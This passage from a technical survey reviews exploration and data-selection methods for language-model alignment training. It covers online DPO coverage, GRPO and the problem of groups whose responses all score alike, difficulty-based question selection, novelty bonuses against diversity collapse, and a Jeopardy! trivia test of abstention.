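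Greedy sampling has a better defence than these constants, which comes from the objective itself. Suppose that one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference policy writes the good response with probability $p$. The best achievable value is then

$$\beta \log\big(1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)\big).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.54 if $p$ is 1%, and about 0.002 if $p$ is one in a million. The KL penalty for writing such a rare response cancels nearly all of its benefit, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. But at $\beta = 0.01$, the one-in-a-million response is worth 0.86. Missing responses this rare matters only when $\beta$ is low enough to let the policy move far from the reference policy.

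Wu and colleagues ran small simulations with six possible actions and prompts described by five numbers. At $\beta = 1$, greedy sampling and optimistic methods had very similar regret, with greedy sampling slightly worse in later rounds. Greedy sampling also converged at $\beta = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1/3$, where the ratio limit is still only 20. With so few actions and such a strong penalty, a learner will almost certainly try every action, so these tests do not cover the conditions in which exploration should matter.

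### Coverage that improves during training

Online DPO works well in practice, often without any bonus. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Suppose that the reference policy writes a good kind of answer once in 1,000 attempts. A first batch of 5,000 pairs of answers contains about ten of them. If training on them raises the rate to 20%, the next 5,000 pairs contain about 2,000, and the policy can learn the finer differences between them. A first batch of 50 pairs would probably contain none, so this improvement would not start.

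Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for policies whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of known features. Let $C$ be the coverage coefficient, which is large when responses that matter under the optimal policy are rare under the reference policy, and let $D$ be the distance between the two policies' parameters. If each batch is larger than a threshold proportional to $C$, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, offline DPO needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. Online DPO needs the larger of $D^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(D/\epsilon)$. With $C = 10{,}000$, $D = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, offline DPO needs a million labels and online DPO about 46,000, ignoring constants.

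The threshold can still be exponentially large, because it depends on $C$, which can grow exponentially with $D$, and $D$ grows like $1/\beta$ if the range of rewards is fixed. Kim and colleagues accept that a learner sampling from the reference policy cannot avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, but they describe a form of exploration that does. It takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, which an optimal design selects before any labels arrive. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on $C$. The method needs a list of known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues did not test it on a language model.

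Their experiments compared online and offline DPO. On Reddit summaries, a small Pythia model improved through five online rounds, while offline DPO levelled off early and began to get worse after its first pass through the data. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 32.0% to 45.4% after three online rounds, compared with 41.3% after offline DPO. The online runs received new labels in every round while the offline runs reused their first batch, so part of the advantage may come from having more labels.

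These runs used $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, where the worst-case ratio is enormous, yet online DPO improved steadily without a bonus. The starting models probably already wrote good responses often enough for improvement to begin. The experiments did not include a method with a bonus, so they cannot show whether a bonus would have reduced the number of labels needed.

### Learning only which response is best

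A developer may not need the whole optimal policy. With best-of-$n$ selection, for example, the reward model only has to rank the best response first. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses this easier goal by measuring the reward lost when a system always gives the response its learned reward function ranks highest.

By this measure, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. With offline labels on responses from the reference policy, the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of labels. This is because a ranking mistake of this kind either happens or does not, and its probability falls exponentially. For example, if the expected loss in round $t$ were $e^{-0.05t}$, the total over infinitely many rounds would be about 20.

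The result requires the best response to every prompt to beat all others by at least a fixed margin, under every reward function the learner considers. Near-ties are common in language, so the objection to APPO's gap assumption applies here too. Kang replies that people may be unable to distinguish responses with nearly equal rewards, but then there is no unique best response to identify.

The constants are again sensitive to $\beta$. If rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the number of rounds in the online bound includes a factor of $e^{4/\beta}$, which is 55 at $\beta = 1$ and about $2 \times 10^{17}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. The offline bound has no such factor, but its constant depends on how often the reference policy generates the responses that need comparing. The theory covers only responses that the reference policy can generate, and an answer generated once in a billion attempts meets that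 condition but may never appear in the data.

Kang reran the six-action simulation with this measure. Greedy learning made almost no further mistakes after about 100 rounds at $\beta = 1$, $1/2$ and $1/3$. Kang had searched for a problem with a clear best action and accepted the 47th candidate, in which the best action led by at least 0.27 on each of 20,000 prompts.

### When each set of assumptions holds

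The case for greedy sampling is convincing when the reference policy already writes good responses often enough for them to appear within the label budget. A response that appears once in 100 attempts will almost certainly turn up in a few hundred pairs. Summaries and ordinary chat answers from a capable fine-tuned model probably meet this condition, which is consistent with the experiments where random selection does as well as an active rule. A strong KL penalty also strengthens the case, because it makes rarer responses less valuable. But Kim and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$, and at those values the greedy theorems offer no useful guarantee, so the evidence has to come from how often good responses appear.

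Even where greedy sampling works, uncertainty estimates may reduce the number of labels needed. Two methods whose regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds can still differ tenfold in the labels they need. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues reported savings of this kind, which are consistent with the theory of greedy sampling.

A bonus such as XPO's is worth considering when $\beta$ is small and the best responses are too rare for ordinary sampling to find, as can happen when a program checks answers to hard problems. The set of plausible alternatives also needs to be fairly small, because XPO's term pushes the policy away from what the reference policy usually writes without favouring any particular alternative, and most of the text that a fine-tuned model avoids is bad. In the two-response example there is only one alternative, so moving away from the usual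 response leads directly to the better one. A language model has far more alternatives, and the bonus can find good ones efficiently only if the model generalises well enough for a few labels to rule out most of the bad ones.

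## Exploration when answers are checked automatically

When a program checks final answers, a policy usually learns from a question only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Exploration can therefore mean choosing questions that are likely to give mixed results, or getting the policy to try new answers to questions it has not yet solved. Resource needs also differ from those of preference learning. Once a question has a reference answer, checking a response takes almost no computing time, but generating responses takes a great deal.

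### Comparing each response with its group

Training on outcome feedback is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its most widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, typically 8 or 16, and the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The advantage of a response is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

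where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The group average replaces a second network that older algorithms train to predict the expected reward.

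If all $G$ responses to a question are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) calls such a set of responses a silent group. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | Chance that all 8 responses get the same reward |
|---|---|
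| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% or 20% | 17% |
| 90% or 10% | 43% |
| 95% or 5% | 66% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% |

This kind of waste tends to grow during training because the policy gets better at the questions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over the same mathematics problems. The share of problems on which at least seven of eight responses were correct rose from 16% to 64%.

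### Why medium difficulty helps

Suppose the advantage were simply $r - p$. A correct response, which occurs with probability $p$, would have an advantage of $1-p$, and a wrong one would have $-p$. The average squared advantage would be

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

which is the variance of the reward. It is largest at a success rate of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 at 95%.

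Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same expression from the KL-regularised objective. The optimal policy multiplies the relative probability of correct responses by $e^{1/\beta}$, so its distance from the reference policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*) = \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta} \;\approx\; \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}.$$

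Bae and colleagues present the last expression as a lower bound for every $\beta$, but it is only an approximation that holds when $\beta$ is large. With $\beta = 1$ and a success rate of 90%, the supposed lower bound is 0.045, but the exact distance is only 0.035. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact distance is largest at a success rate of about 10%, so when the KL penalty is weak, this argument favours hard questions over medium ones.

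GRPO's division by $s$ also weakens the case for aiming at a success rate of exactly 50%. Sha and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a mixed group have the same sum however many responses are correct, so a question's expected signal is proportional to its chance of producing a mixed group. A question with a 20% success rate gives 64% as much signal as one with a 50% rate by the variance formula, but 84% as much by this measure.

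Bae and colleagues generated 16 responses to each question and kept only questions whose success rate fell within a set range, such as 20% to 80%, until the batch was full. This raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by about 4 percentage points over plain GRPO for models of three and seven billion parameters. The method overtook plain GRPO in less than half as many updates. The update count leaves out the responses generated for rejected questions, but they also report that training took less time.

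### A success rate near one half is not epistemic uncertainty

A learner may estimate a 50% success rate because the policy has solved the question in half of many attempts. It may also do so because the policy has never tried the question, and might always solve it or never solve it. When the success rate $p$ is itself uncertain, with mean $\bar p$, the variance of a single reward splits into two parts:

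$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

The first part is the variation that GRPO can learn from. The second is epistemic uncertainty about the success rate. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the first part is 1/6 and the second is 1/12. After hundreds of attempts with about as many successes as failures, the first part makes up almost all of the 1/4.

This reverses the usual preference for uncertain examples. In preference learning, epistemic uncertainty is the reason to request a label, and labels are wasted on examples where they vary randomly. GRPO instead gets its signal from random variation in the policy's own results, and a question is less promising when its success rate is poorly known. A 50% success rate also doesn't show that the policy has nearly mastered a question, since a policy that guesses on true-or-false questions succeeds just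 as often.

Sha and colleagues build this into their acquisition function. They describe the success rate by a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which act as counts of successes and failures. The expected chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - \frac{(a)_G + (b)_G}{(a+b)_G}, \qquad (a)_G = a(a+1)\cdots(a+G-1).$$

With $G = 8$, the score is 99% when $a = b = 50$, 78% when $a = b = 1$, and 21% when $a = b = 0.1$, although the mean success rate is 50% in all three cases. The last case describes a question that the policy probably either always or never solves.

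### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Dynamic sampling, part of a GRPO variant called DAPO, is a simple way to avoid silent groups. It generates responses to more questions than the batch needs and discards the silent groups, but only after spending the compute to generate them. In tests reported in *MaPP* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), dynamic sampling used about 2.25 million responses, compared with 563,000 for methods that choose questions in advance.

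Those methods usually predict difficulty from earlier results. MoPPS keeps a beta distribution for each question and uses Thompson sampling to find questions of medium difficulty. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) introduces a method that shares predictions across questions. Both methods need some results from the policy before their predictions are useful.

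ThinkPrior, the method of Sha and colleagues, gets its first estimates from a smaller model, which answers each question 16 times. These results count as about four observations in the beta distribution. A question the smaller model answers correctly 8 times starts with a score of 89%, while one it answers correctly all 16 times starts at about 0.1%. After each group, the policy's own results update the counts.

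The experiments trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 250 problems for 60 steps. During the first ten steps, 38% of groups were silent with random selection, 14% with ThinkPrior, and 20% with ThinkPrior's score but no information from the smaller model. In 16 further runs of each of the two score-based methods, ThinkPrior produced less than half as many early silent groups as the version without that information, but final accuracy differed by only 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

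Combining ThinkPrior with dynamic sampling reduced the number of responses generated per run by 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381, at the same accuracy. The preparation had required 4,000 responses from the smaller model. If each of these took half as much compute as one from the policy, developers would need three runs on the same questions to save more compute than the preparation used.

ThinkPrior can also overlook useful questions. Of the 76 questions most likely to give mixed groups, 21 started near the bottom of the ranking because the smaller model had solved them either every time or never. At least 14 of the 21 entered training by step 30, but a rule that always picks the highest-scoring questions has no built-in way to correct a score that is wrongly low.

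Ren and colleagues use the same expected chance of a mixed group but draw questions with probability proportional to it, so low-scoring questions still have some chance of selection. They also halve the weight of old results at each update, because the policy keeps changing. A second part of their method, MaPP, replaces each response's advantage with an average over the groups that might have occurred. Without this averaging, GRPO gives a correct response an advantage of 2.65 if the other seven responses in its group are wrong, but 0.38 if six of them are correct.

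With a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, MaPP averaged 62.0% over five benchmarks. Random selection averaged 56.1%, MoPPS 59.5%, and dynamic sampling, which used four times as many responses, 60.4%. Tests on two of the benchmarks suggest that selection was the less important part of MaPP.

| Method | Average over two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO with random questions | 58.8% |
| MaPP's question selection only | 62.1% |
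| MoPPS | 63.2% |
| MaPP's advantages only | 63.3% |
| Both parts of MaPP | 65.2% |

MaPP's selection rule alone scored lower than MoPPS, so these results do not show that averaging over the uncertain success rate beats Thompson sampling. MaPP's two parts together gained 6.4 points, less than the 7.7-point sum of their separate gains, although Ren and colleagues write that the combined gain is larger than the sum.

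### Uncertainty consistency

In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether standard active-learning rules work for RLVR. They trained a small Qwen model on 10% of MATH, a dataset of 7,500 competition problems, and repeated each experiment five times. Random selection reached 31.0%, compared with 30.8% for choosing the problems with the highest perplexity, 30.4% and 31.1% for two rules for choosing varied problems, and 30.9% for asking a language model to pick useful problems. Training on the full dataset reached 33.2%.

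Perplexity measures how improbable a response was under the policy. It is 1.1 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 if every token had a probability of 0.3. Yi and colleagues call this subjective uncertainty, and use the term objective uncertainty for how often the checker marks responses wrong. They found that correct responses with high perplexity produced very large gradients, which made training unstable. A token with a probability of 0.3 has much more room to rise than one with a probability of 0.9. They therefore look for questions on which correct responses have low perplexity and wrong ones have high perplexity.

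For selection before training, they generate $K = 64$ responses per question and compute the point-biserial correlation, an ordinary correlation in which one variable takes only two values:

$$r_{pb} = \frac{\bar U_1 - \bar U_0}{s_U}\sqrt{\frac{K_0K_1}{K^2}}.$$

Here $\bar U_1$ and $\bar U_0$ are the average perplexities of the $K_1$ correct and $K_0$ wrong responses, and $s_U$ is the standard deviation of all the perplexities. Suppose two correct responses have perplexities of 1.1 and 1.3, and two wrong ones have 1.5 and 1.9. The correlation is then −0.85. If the first two were wrong and the last two correct, it would be +0.85. The method trains on the questions with the lowest correlations.

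With only eight responses per question during training, this correlation is hard to estimate. The online version uses the advantages instead:

$$r_{\text{online}} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{A_j>0}\frac{A_j}{U_j} + \gamma\sum_{A_j<0}\frac{A_j}{U_j}\right),$$

where $U_j$ is the perplexity of response $j$ and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the wrong responses. The policy answers every question in the batch, and training uses only those with the highest scores. Yi and colleagues prove that the two measures are negatively related, so a high online score should correspond to a low correlation. But the proof assumes that perplexity does not depend on whether a response is correct, which is the relationship that the score is supposed to detect. Their measurements on six combinations of models and datasets give better support.

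The table shows accuracy on MATH after training with 30% of the data. "Before" means selection happened once, before training, and "during" means it happened within each batch.

| Selection rule | Qwen 7B, before | Qwen 7B, during | Qwen 3B, before | Qwen 3B, during | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.8 | 68.2 | 62.2 | 58.8 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 71.0 | 72.1 | 61.6 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
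| Highest entropy | 70.3 | 71.8 | 62.9 | 62.8 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| Uncertainty consistency | 72.1 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Full dataset | 73.2 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

Selecting by consistency during training came within half a point of the full dataset's accuracy on MATH. It also came close on GSM8K and on DAPO-Math-17K, a harder collection. On DAPO-Math-17K it reached 33.8%, compared with 34.0% for the full data and 27.1% for random selection. With 10% of the data, accuracy on MATH was about 1.8 points below that of the full dataset.

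Standard rules did no better than random selection only when selection happened before training. During training, selecting for the highest perplexity scored 3.9 points above random selection on the larger Qwen model, and selecting by consistency scored 4.7 points above it. However, random selection did worse during training than before it, which makes it a weak baseline for these gains. This is probably because selection during training keeps only 30% of each batch, while selection before training fills whole batches from a smaller pool.

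Some of the benefit may come from ordinary difficulty selection. All correct responses in a group share one advantage and all wrong ones share another, so the online score can be rewritten, up to a constant, as

$$\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\left[\overline{(1/U)}_{\text{correct}} - \gamma\,\overline{(1/U)}_{\text{wrong}}\right],$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct responses and the bars denote averages. The first factor is the standard deviation of the reward. Yi and colleagues found that small values of $\gamma$, such as 0.1, worked best. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the four responses in the earlier example score 0.39, the reversed case scores 0.26 and any silent group scores zero. The rule therefore favours mixed groups even when perplexity and correctness disagree. Yi and colleagues showed that choosing the hardest questions works badly, but their main comparison has no rule that simply chooses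 questions of medium difficulty.

The paper presents the method as a way to reduce the cost of annotating answers. But both scores require the checker to mark responses to every candidate question, so developers need all the reference answers before they select any questions. Generating 64 responses to each of the 7,500 MATH problems also produces 480,000 responses, compared with only about 102,000 in the full training run (50 steps of 256 questions, with eight responses each). The online version avoids this extra generation and reduces the computing needed for updates, but it still generates responses to the questions it discards.

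### How training reduces variety

Choosing better questions does not prevent diversity collapse, in which the policy's responses to a question become more alike as training continues. Researchers usually measure the effect with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct, which is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a question with success rate $p$. *OrderGrad* (2026) cites experiments in which the model before RLVR overtook the trained model on pass@$k$ once $k$ was large enough.

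Chen and colleagues measured pass@1 and pass@256 on two difficult benchmarks. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (October 2026) reports that three measures of variety among a Qwen 2.5 model's correct responses fell after GRPO on each of six mathematics benchmarks.

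Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to how little most updates can add to pass@256. A small increase in the success rate $p$ raises pass@$k$ by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times that increase. For $k = 256$, this multiplier is 198 at a success rate of 0.1%, 20 at 1%, and practically zero at 12.5%. They reason that if one of eight responses is correct, the question is already solvable within 256 attempts, so further training only concentrates probability on responses that are already likely. This slightly overstates the case, because the policy occasionally produces a correct response among eight on a question with a true success rate of 0.1%, where pass@256 is only 23%.

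By the same reasoning, selecting questions by difficulty has a drawback. Questions with a success rate near 50% give GRPO the most signal, but raising that rate further does not improve pass@256. When Chen and colleagues trained only on questions with no correct response among eight, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no signal from such questions, but in this analysis a wrong response has a reward of −1, so training can push the policy away from it. Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary training made some unsolvable problems solvable but made a larger number of solvable ones unsolvable, so average pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems.

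Loss of variety on some questions also spreads to others. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared the responses GRPO generated over a whole training run with the same number from the model before this training. GRPO solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer. It also produced fewer distinct final answers to questions it had never solved. Those questions gave no reward signal, so the loss of variety must have come from training on other questions.

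### Bonuses for rare final answers

Song and colleagues counter this by rewarding unusual final answers. The number of possible reasoning texts is astronomically large, but the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average, even over many attempts. A program can count these exactly. The basic bonus for answer $a$ to question $x$ is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

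where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the policy has given that answer. Training adds a small multiple of this bonus to the advantage. Optimistic methods for preference data likewise favour responses with little feedback, but they have no such short list of outcomes to count.

The basic bonus helped the policy solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suggest that the policy wasted attempts by returning to wrong answers. The checker makes no random errors, so one attempt is enough to establish that an answer is wrong. Their better version subtracts a constant $b_0$ from the bonus. With $b_0 = 0.5$, an answer gets a positive bonus on its first three appearances and a negative one after the fourth. On the easier dataset they used $b_0 = 1$, so the method only penalises repetition. If every response in a group is correct, the bonus is zero.

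An alternative, the batch penalty, lowers the advantage of answers that occur several times in the current group, regardless of how often they occurred earlier in training. The historical bonus encourages the policy to cover many answers over the course of training, but it could in principle reward a group of eight identical answers if that answer had been rare before. The batch penalty encourages variety within each group, but the policy could still repeat the same eight answers in every group.

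### The bandit argument and its assumption

The theory treats each reasoning text as one of $K$ actions and each final answer as one of $m$ outcomes, where $m$ is much smaller than $K$ and the reward depends only on the outcome. Song and colleagues prove that the learning time can still grow in proportion to $K$. Suppose only one of a million texts leads to the right answer, and trying one text reveals nothing about the others. Any learner may then need on the order of a million attempts, even if there are only 50 possible answers.

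The better result requires the learner to generalise. In the strongest version of this assumption, once the learner has seen one text that leads to an answer, it can recognise and avoid every other text that leads to the same answer. It then needs at most 50 attempts to see all 50 answers, and its total regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{mT\log T}$, as in a bandit with $m$ actions.

Song and colleagues also analyse a weaker assumption, under which the learner can exclude only part of the texts that lead to an answer it has seen. Let $p_*$ be the share of texts that lead to the right answer, and $\bar\rho$ the share of all texts that the learner can exclude because they lead to known wrong answers. The expected number of attempts before the first success is at most

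$$\frac{1-\bar\rho}{p_*}.$$

If $p_*$ is one in a million and the learner can exclude 90% of texts, this still leaves 100,000 attempts. Counting answers is easy, but the benefit depends on how much penalizing one text lowers the probability of others with the same answer. The theory assumes this effect, and only experiments can show how strong it is in a language model.

### Effects on one attempt and on many

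Song and colleagues trained two models on MATH and on 3,840 problems from the DAPO collection, with three runs per method. The table gives pass@1 and pass@32 at the end of training, averaged over several competition benchmarks.

| Model and training data | GRPO | With historical bonus | With batch penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 21.5% / 39.5% | 22.8% / 41.7% | 23.8% / 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAPO | 19.6% / 36.2% | 24.2% / 39.3% | 22.7% / 41.0% |
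| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 38.1% / 59.3% | 39.1% / 57.8% | 38.2% / 61.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DAPO | 39.9% / 58.0% | 41.9% / 58.9% | 41.2% / 59.4% |

The historical bonus raised single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) in all four settings, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The batch penalty raised pass@32 in all four, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. Some of these gains come from slowing the decline late in training. When Song and colleagues compared the best checkpoint of each method, the historical bonus still led GRPO by 1.0 to 2.5 points on pass@1, but on pass@32 the difference ranged from −2.6 to +1.5. GRPO's best pass@32 was higher than the batch penalty's final score in every setting. A developer who cares mainly about success over many attempts might gain more by stopping GRPO early, although that checkpoint may have lower single-attempt accuracy.

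They also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. It solved more of these with the bonuses than with GRPO, and the advantage was larger than on the other datasets. But training on such questions did not meaningfully improve test results under any method.

### Counting states within the reasoning

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, which rewards novelty in the reasoning itself. A second copy of the language model estimates, at each token of the response, how often similar states have occurred. It uses the random coin flips described earlier for preference data, with 20 flips per state.

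In the theory, only the reward is uncertain, because the next state is always the text so far plus the new token. The method therefore adds up the estimated reward variance at each token and takes the square root. For long responses, this gives a much smaller total than adding the standard deviations, as Mehta and colleagues do in their dropout bounds. However, in RLVR the reward for every step before the last is known to be zero, so treating a token's novelty as uncertainty about its reward is a heuristic. The bonus used in practice also divides the sum by the length of the response.

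MERCI excludes most tokens from the bonus. It keeps those with the highest novelty in each response, but drops isolated ones and irrelevant material such as program code in a mathematics answer. It then standardises the bonuses within the group, sets negative ones to zero and limits how far they can change an advantage. The limit is a fixed fraction of the original advantage, so it is zero when every response in the group receives the same reward. Unlike the bonuses of Song and colleagues, MERCI gives no direct signal on questions for which every response is wrong. It can only change how much weight each response gets in groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses.

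Adding MERCI to GRPO raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5% to 42.2%. Adding it to DAPO raised the average from 42.2% to 44.9%. Accuracy improved on every benchmark in both cases. Many-attempt results were less consistent. With GRPO, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of only three questions out of 30, and many-attempt success fell slightly on three of the other benchmarks.

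In a test on writing database queries, MERCI restored only part of the variety lost with GRPO. On Spider, a set of queries unlike those in the training data, the original Llama model found a correct query within 16 attempts 94.6% of the time. This fell to 82.9% with GRPO and rose to 85.6% when MERCI was added. The accuracy of the model's most likely response rose from 69.0% to 74.7% with GRPO and to 78.0% with MERCI.

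More recent work also changes how the policy generates responses. *Guided-RLVR* (October 2026) learns which word or phrase to encourage at the start of a sentence when the policy is very uncertain how to continue. This could produce lines of reasoning that the policy would rarely start on its own, whereas a bonus can only reinforce a response after the policy has written it.

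## The test on Jeopardy! trivia

If a checker returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a wrong guess scores the same as declining to answer. Mehta and colleagues built a trivia dataset that ranks declining above a wrong answer, to test whether active selection helps a model learn when not to answer. Active selection helped modestly when the training pairs came from stored data. When the policy wrote the responses itself, it rarely declined under either active or random selection.

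### The clues and the ranking

The dataset starts from 217,000 clues and answers from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. GPT-3.5 wrote a plausible wrong answer to each clue. For a clue about whose theory Galileo was under house arrest for espousing, the correct answer is Copernicus and a suitable wrong one is Brahe. GPT-3.5 needed the clue's category to keep its answers on topic, and the correct answer to avoid giving it by accident.

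Contestants on Jeopardy! lose points for a wrong response but not for staying silent. The dataset likewise ranks a correct answer above an empty response, and an empty response above a wrong answer.

This ranking does not determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Let $r_c$, $r_0$ and $r_w$ be the rewards for a correct answer, an empty response and a wrong answer. If the model's answer is correct with probability $p$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when

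$$p > \frac{r_0 - r_w}{r_c - r_w}.$$

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, the language model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer earns −3 instead, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Both sets of rewards rank the three outcomes in the same order. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a reward gap from how often raters choose the worse response. The labels here always follow the ranking, so the right threshold cannot be determined from them.

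### Why the test counts abstentions

Mehta and colleagues did not expect training to raise accuracy, because one trivia fact rarely helps with another. In their example, a model that learns the names of the first two US presidents cannot infer from them that the third was Jefferson. A model could still learn a habit that applies to new questions, such as leaving the answer blank when it is unsure.

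They therefore measured the null rate, the share of questions on which the policy abstains. They calculated it separately for questions the policy would have answered correctly and questions it would have answered wrongly. An ideal policy would have a null rate of 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

To find out what the policy would have said when it abstained, Mehta and colleagues made it write a non-empty answer to every question, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer matched the correct one. They also recorded the probability of an empty response and whether that was the policy's most likely output.

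Suppose a policy would get 300 of 1,000 questions right, and abstains as follows.

| | Would be right | Would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 294 | 595 |
| Abstains | 6 | 105 |

The policy's null rates are 2% and 15%. With one point for each correct answer and one point off for each wrong one, abstaining raises its score from −400 to −301. Leaving 111 questions blank at random would also raise the score, to about −356, because most of the policy's answers are wrong. The difference between the null rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone, since it would be close to zero if the policy abstained at random.

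### Training on stored pairs

The experiment with stored data used a seven-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. After supervised fine-tuning, Mehta and colleagues continued training it in four ways, each with 100,000 examples:

- AE-DPO chose prompts on which the value of the best response was most uncertain.
- US-DPO chose prompts whose responses had the most variable log-probabilities under dropout.
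- Ordinary DPO chose prompts at random.
- Further supervised fine-tuning also used random prompts.

None of the four methods improved accuracy on the test questions. Only AE-DPO taught the policy to abstain more often on questions that it would have answered wrongly, and the increase was modest. Ordinary DPO quickly taught the policy not to abstain. No method made the policy abstain on more than a couple of percent of the questions that it would have answered correctly, so AE-DPO's extra abstentions were mostly on likely errors. But the plotted rates show that even the best policy abstained on less than 20% of the questions that it would have answered wrongly, and it would still have given wrong answers to the rest.

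The comparison with US-DPO is more informative than the one with random selection, because both active methods use the same dropout estimates. It suggests that selecting for uncertainty alone was not enough, and that it mattered whether the uncertainty affected which response was best.

AE-DPO may also have changed the mix of training pairs. At the start of training, every response has an implicit reward of about zero. Suppose the dropout bounds are ±0.2 for an empty response, ±1 for a correct answer and ±2 for a wrong one. AE-DPO scores each pair by subtracting the highest lower bound from the highest upper bound. A pair with an empty response and a wrong answer scores 2.2, while a pair with a correct answer and an empty response scores 1.2. AE-DPO would then select more pairs in which abstaining wins than loses. This could make the policy abstain more often without teaching it anything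 about the limits of its knowledge.

The results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. A general push towards abstaining should also have raised the null rate on questions the policy could answer, but that rate stayed very low. US-DPO would favour the same pairs, yet it did not increase abstention. Counting the pairs of each kind that AE-DPO and US-DPO selected would show how much the mix of pairs mattered.

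The wrong answers in the stored pairs also came from GPT-3.5 rather than from the policy. If the policy would never have answered "Brahe", ranking "Brahe" below an empty response does little to correct the mistakes the policy does make. Training on the policy's own wrong answers would address those mistakes more directly, but it has a different problem.

### Training on fresh responses

In the online experiments, the policy generated the responses during training. Mehta and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B using either AE-Borda-DPO or random selection. GPT-4o-mini chose the preferred response in each pair. GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers with those of the model before preference training, judging each pair in both orders.

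Neither selection method significantly improved the win rate. AE-Borda-DPO led to more abstention than random selection on questions the policy would have answered wrongly, but abstention was rare with both methods, and rarer than with stored data. The policies almost never abstained when they would have been right, as desired, but any policy that rarely abstains would do the same.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the low rates to not being able to control what the pairs contain. Someone building a stored dataset can put an empty response in as many pairs as they like, but in online training one appears only if the policy produces it. If the policy does so 2% of the time, only about 4% of random pairs contain an empty response, and the rest give no direct feedback on abstaining. This resembles the two-response example from Xie and colleagues, in which online DPO learns nothing about a good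 response until the policy writes it.

AE-Borda-DPO's selection rule may make empty responses even rarer. It compares the candidate with the highest upper bound to a random response from the reference policy. The dropout bounds add up uncertainty over tokens, and an empty response has only one token, the one that ends it, so its bounds are usually narrow. Longer answers with similar estimated rewards will have higher upper bounds, so empty responses would enter the comparisons mainly as random opponents, in about 2% of pairs.

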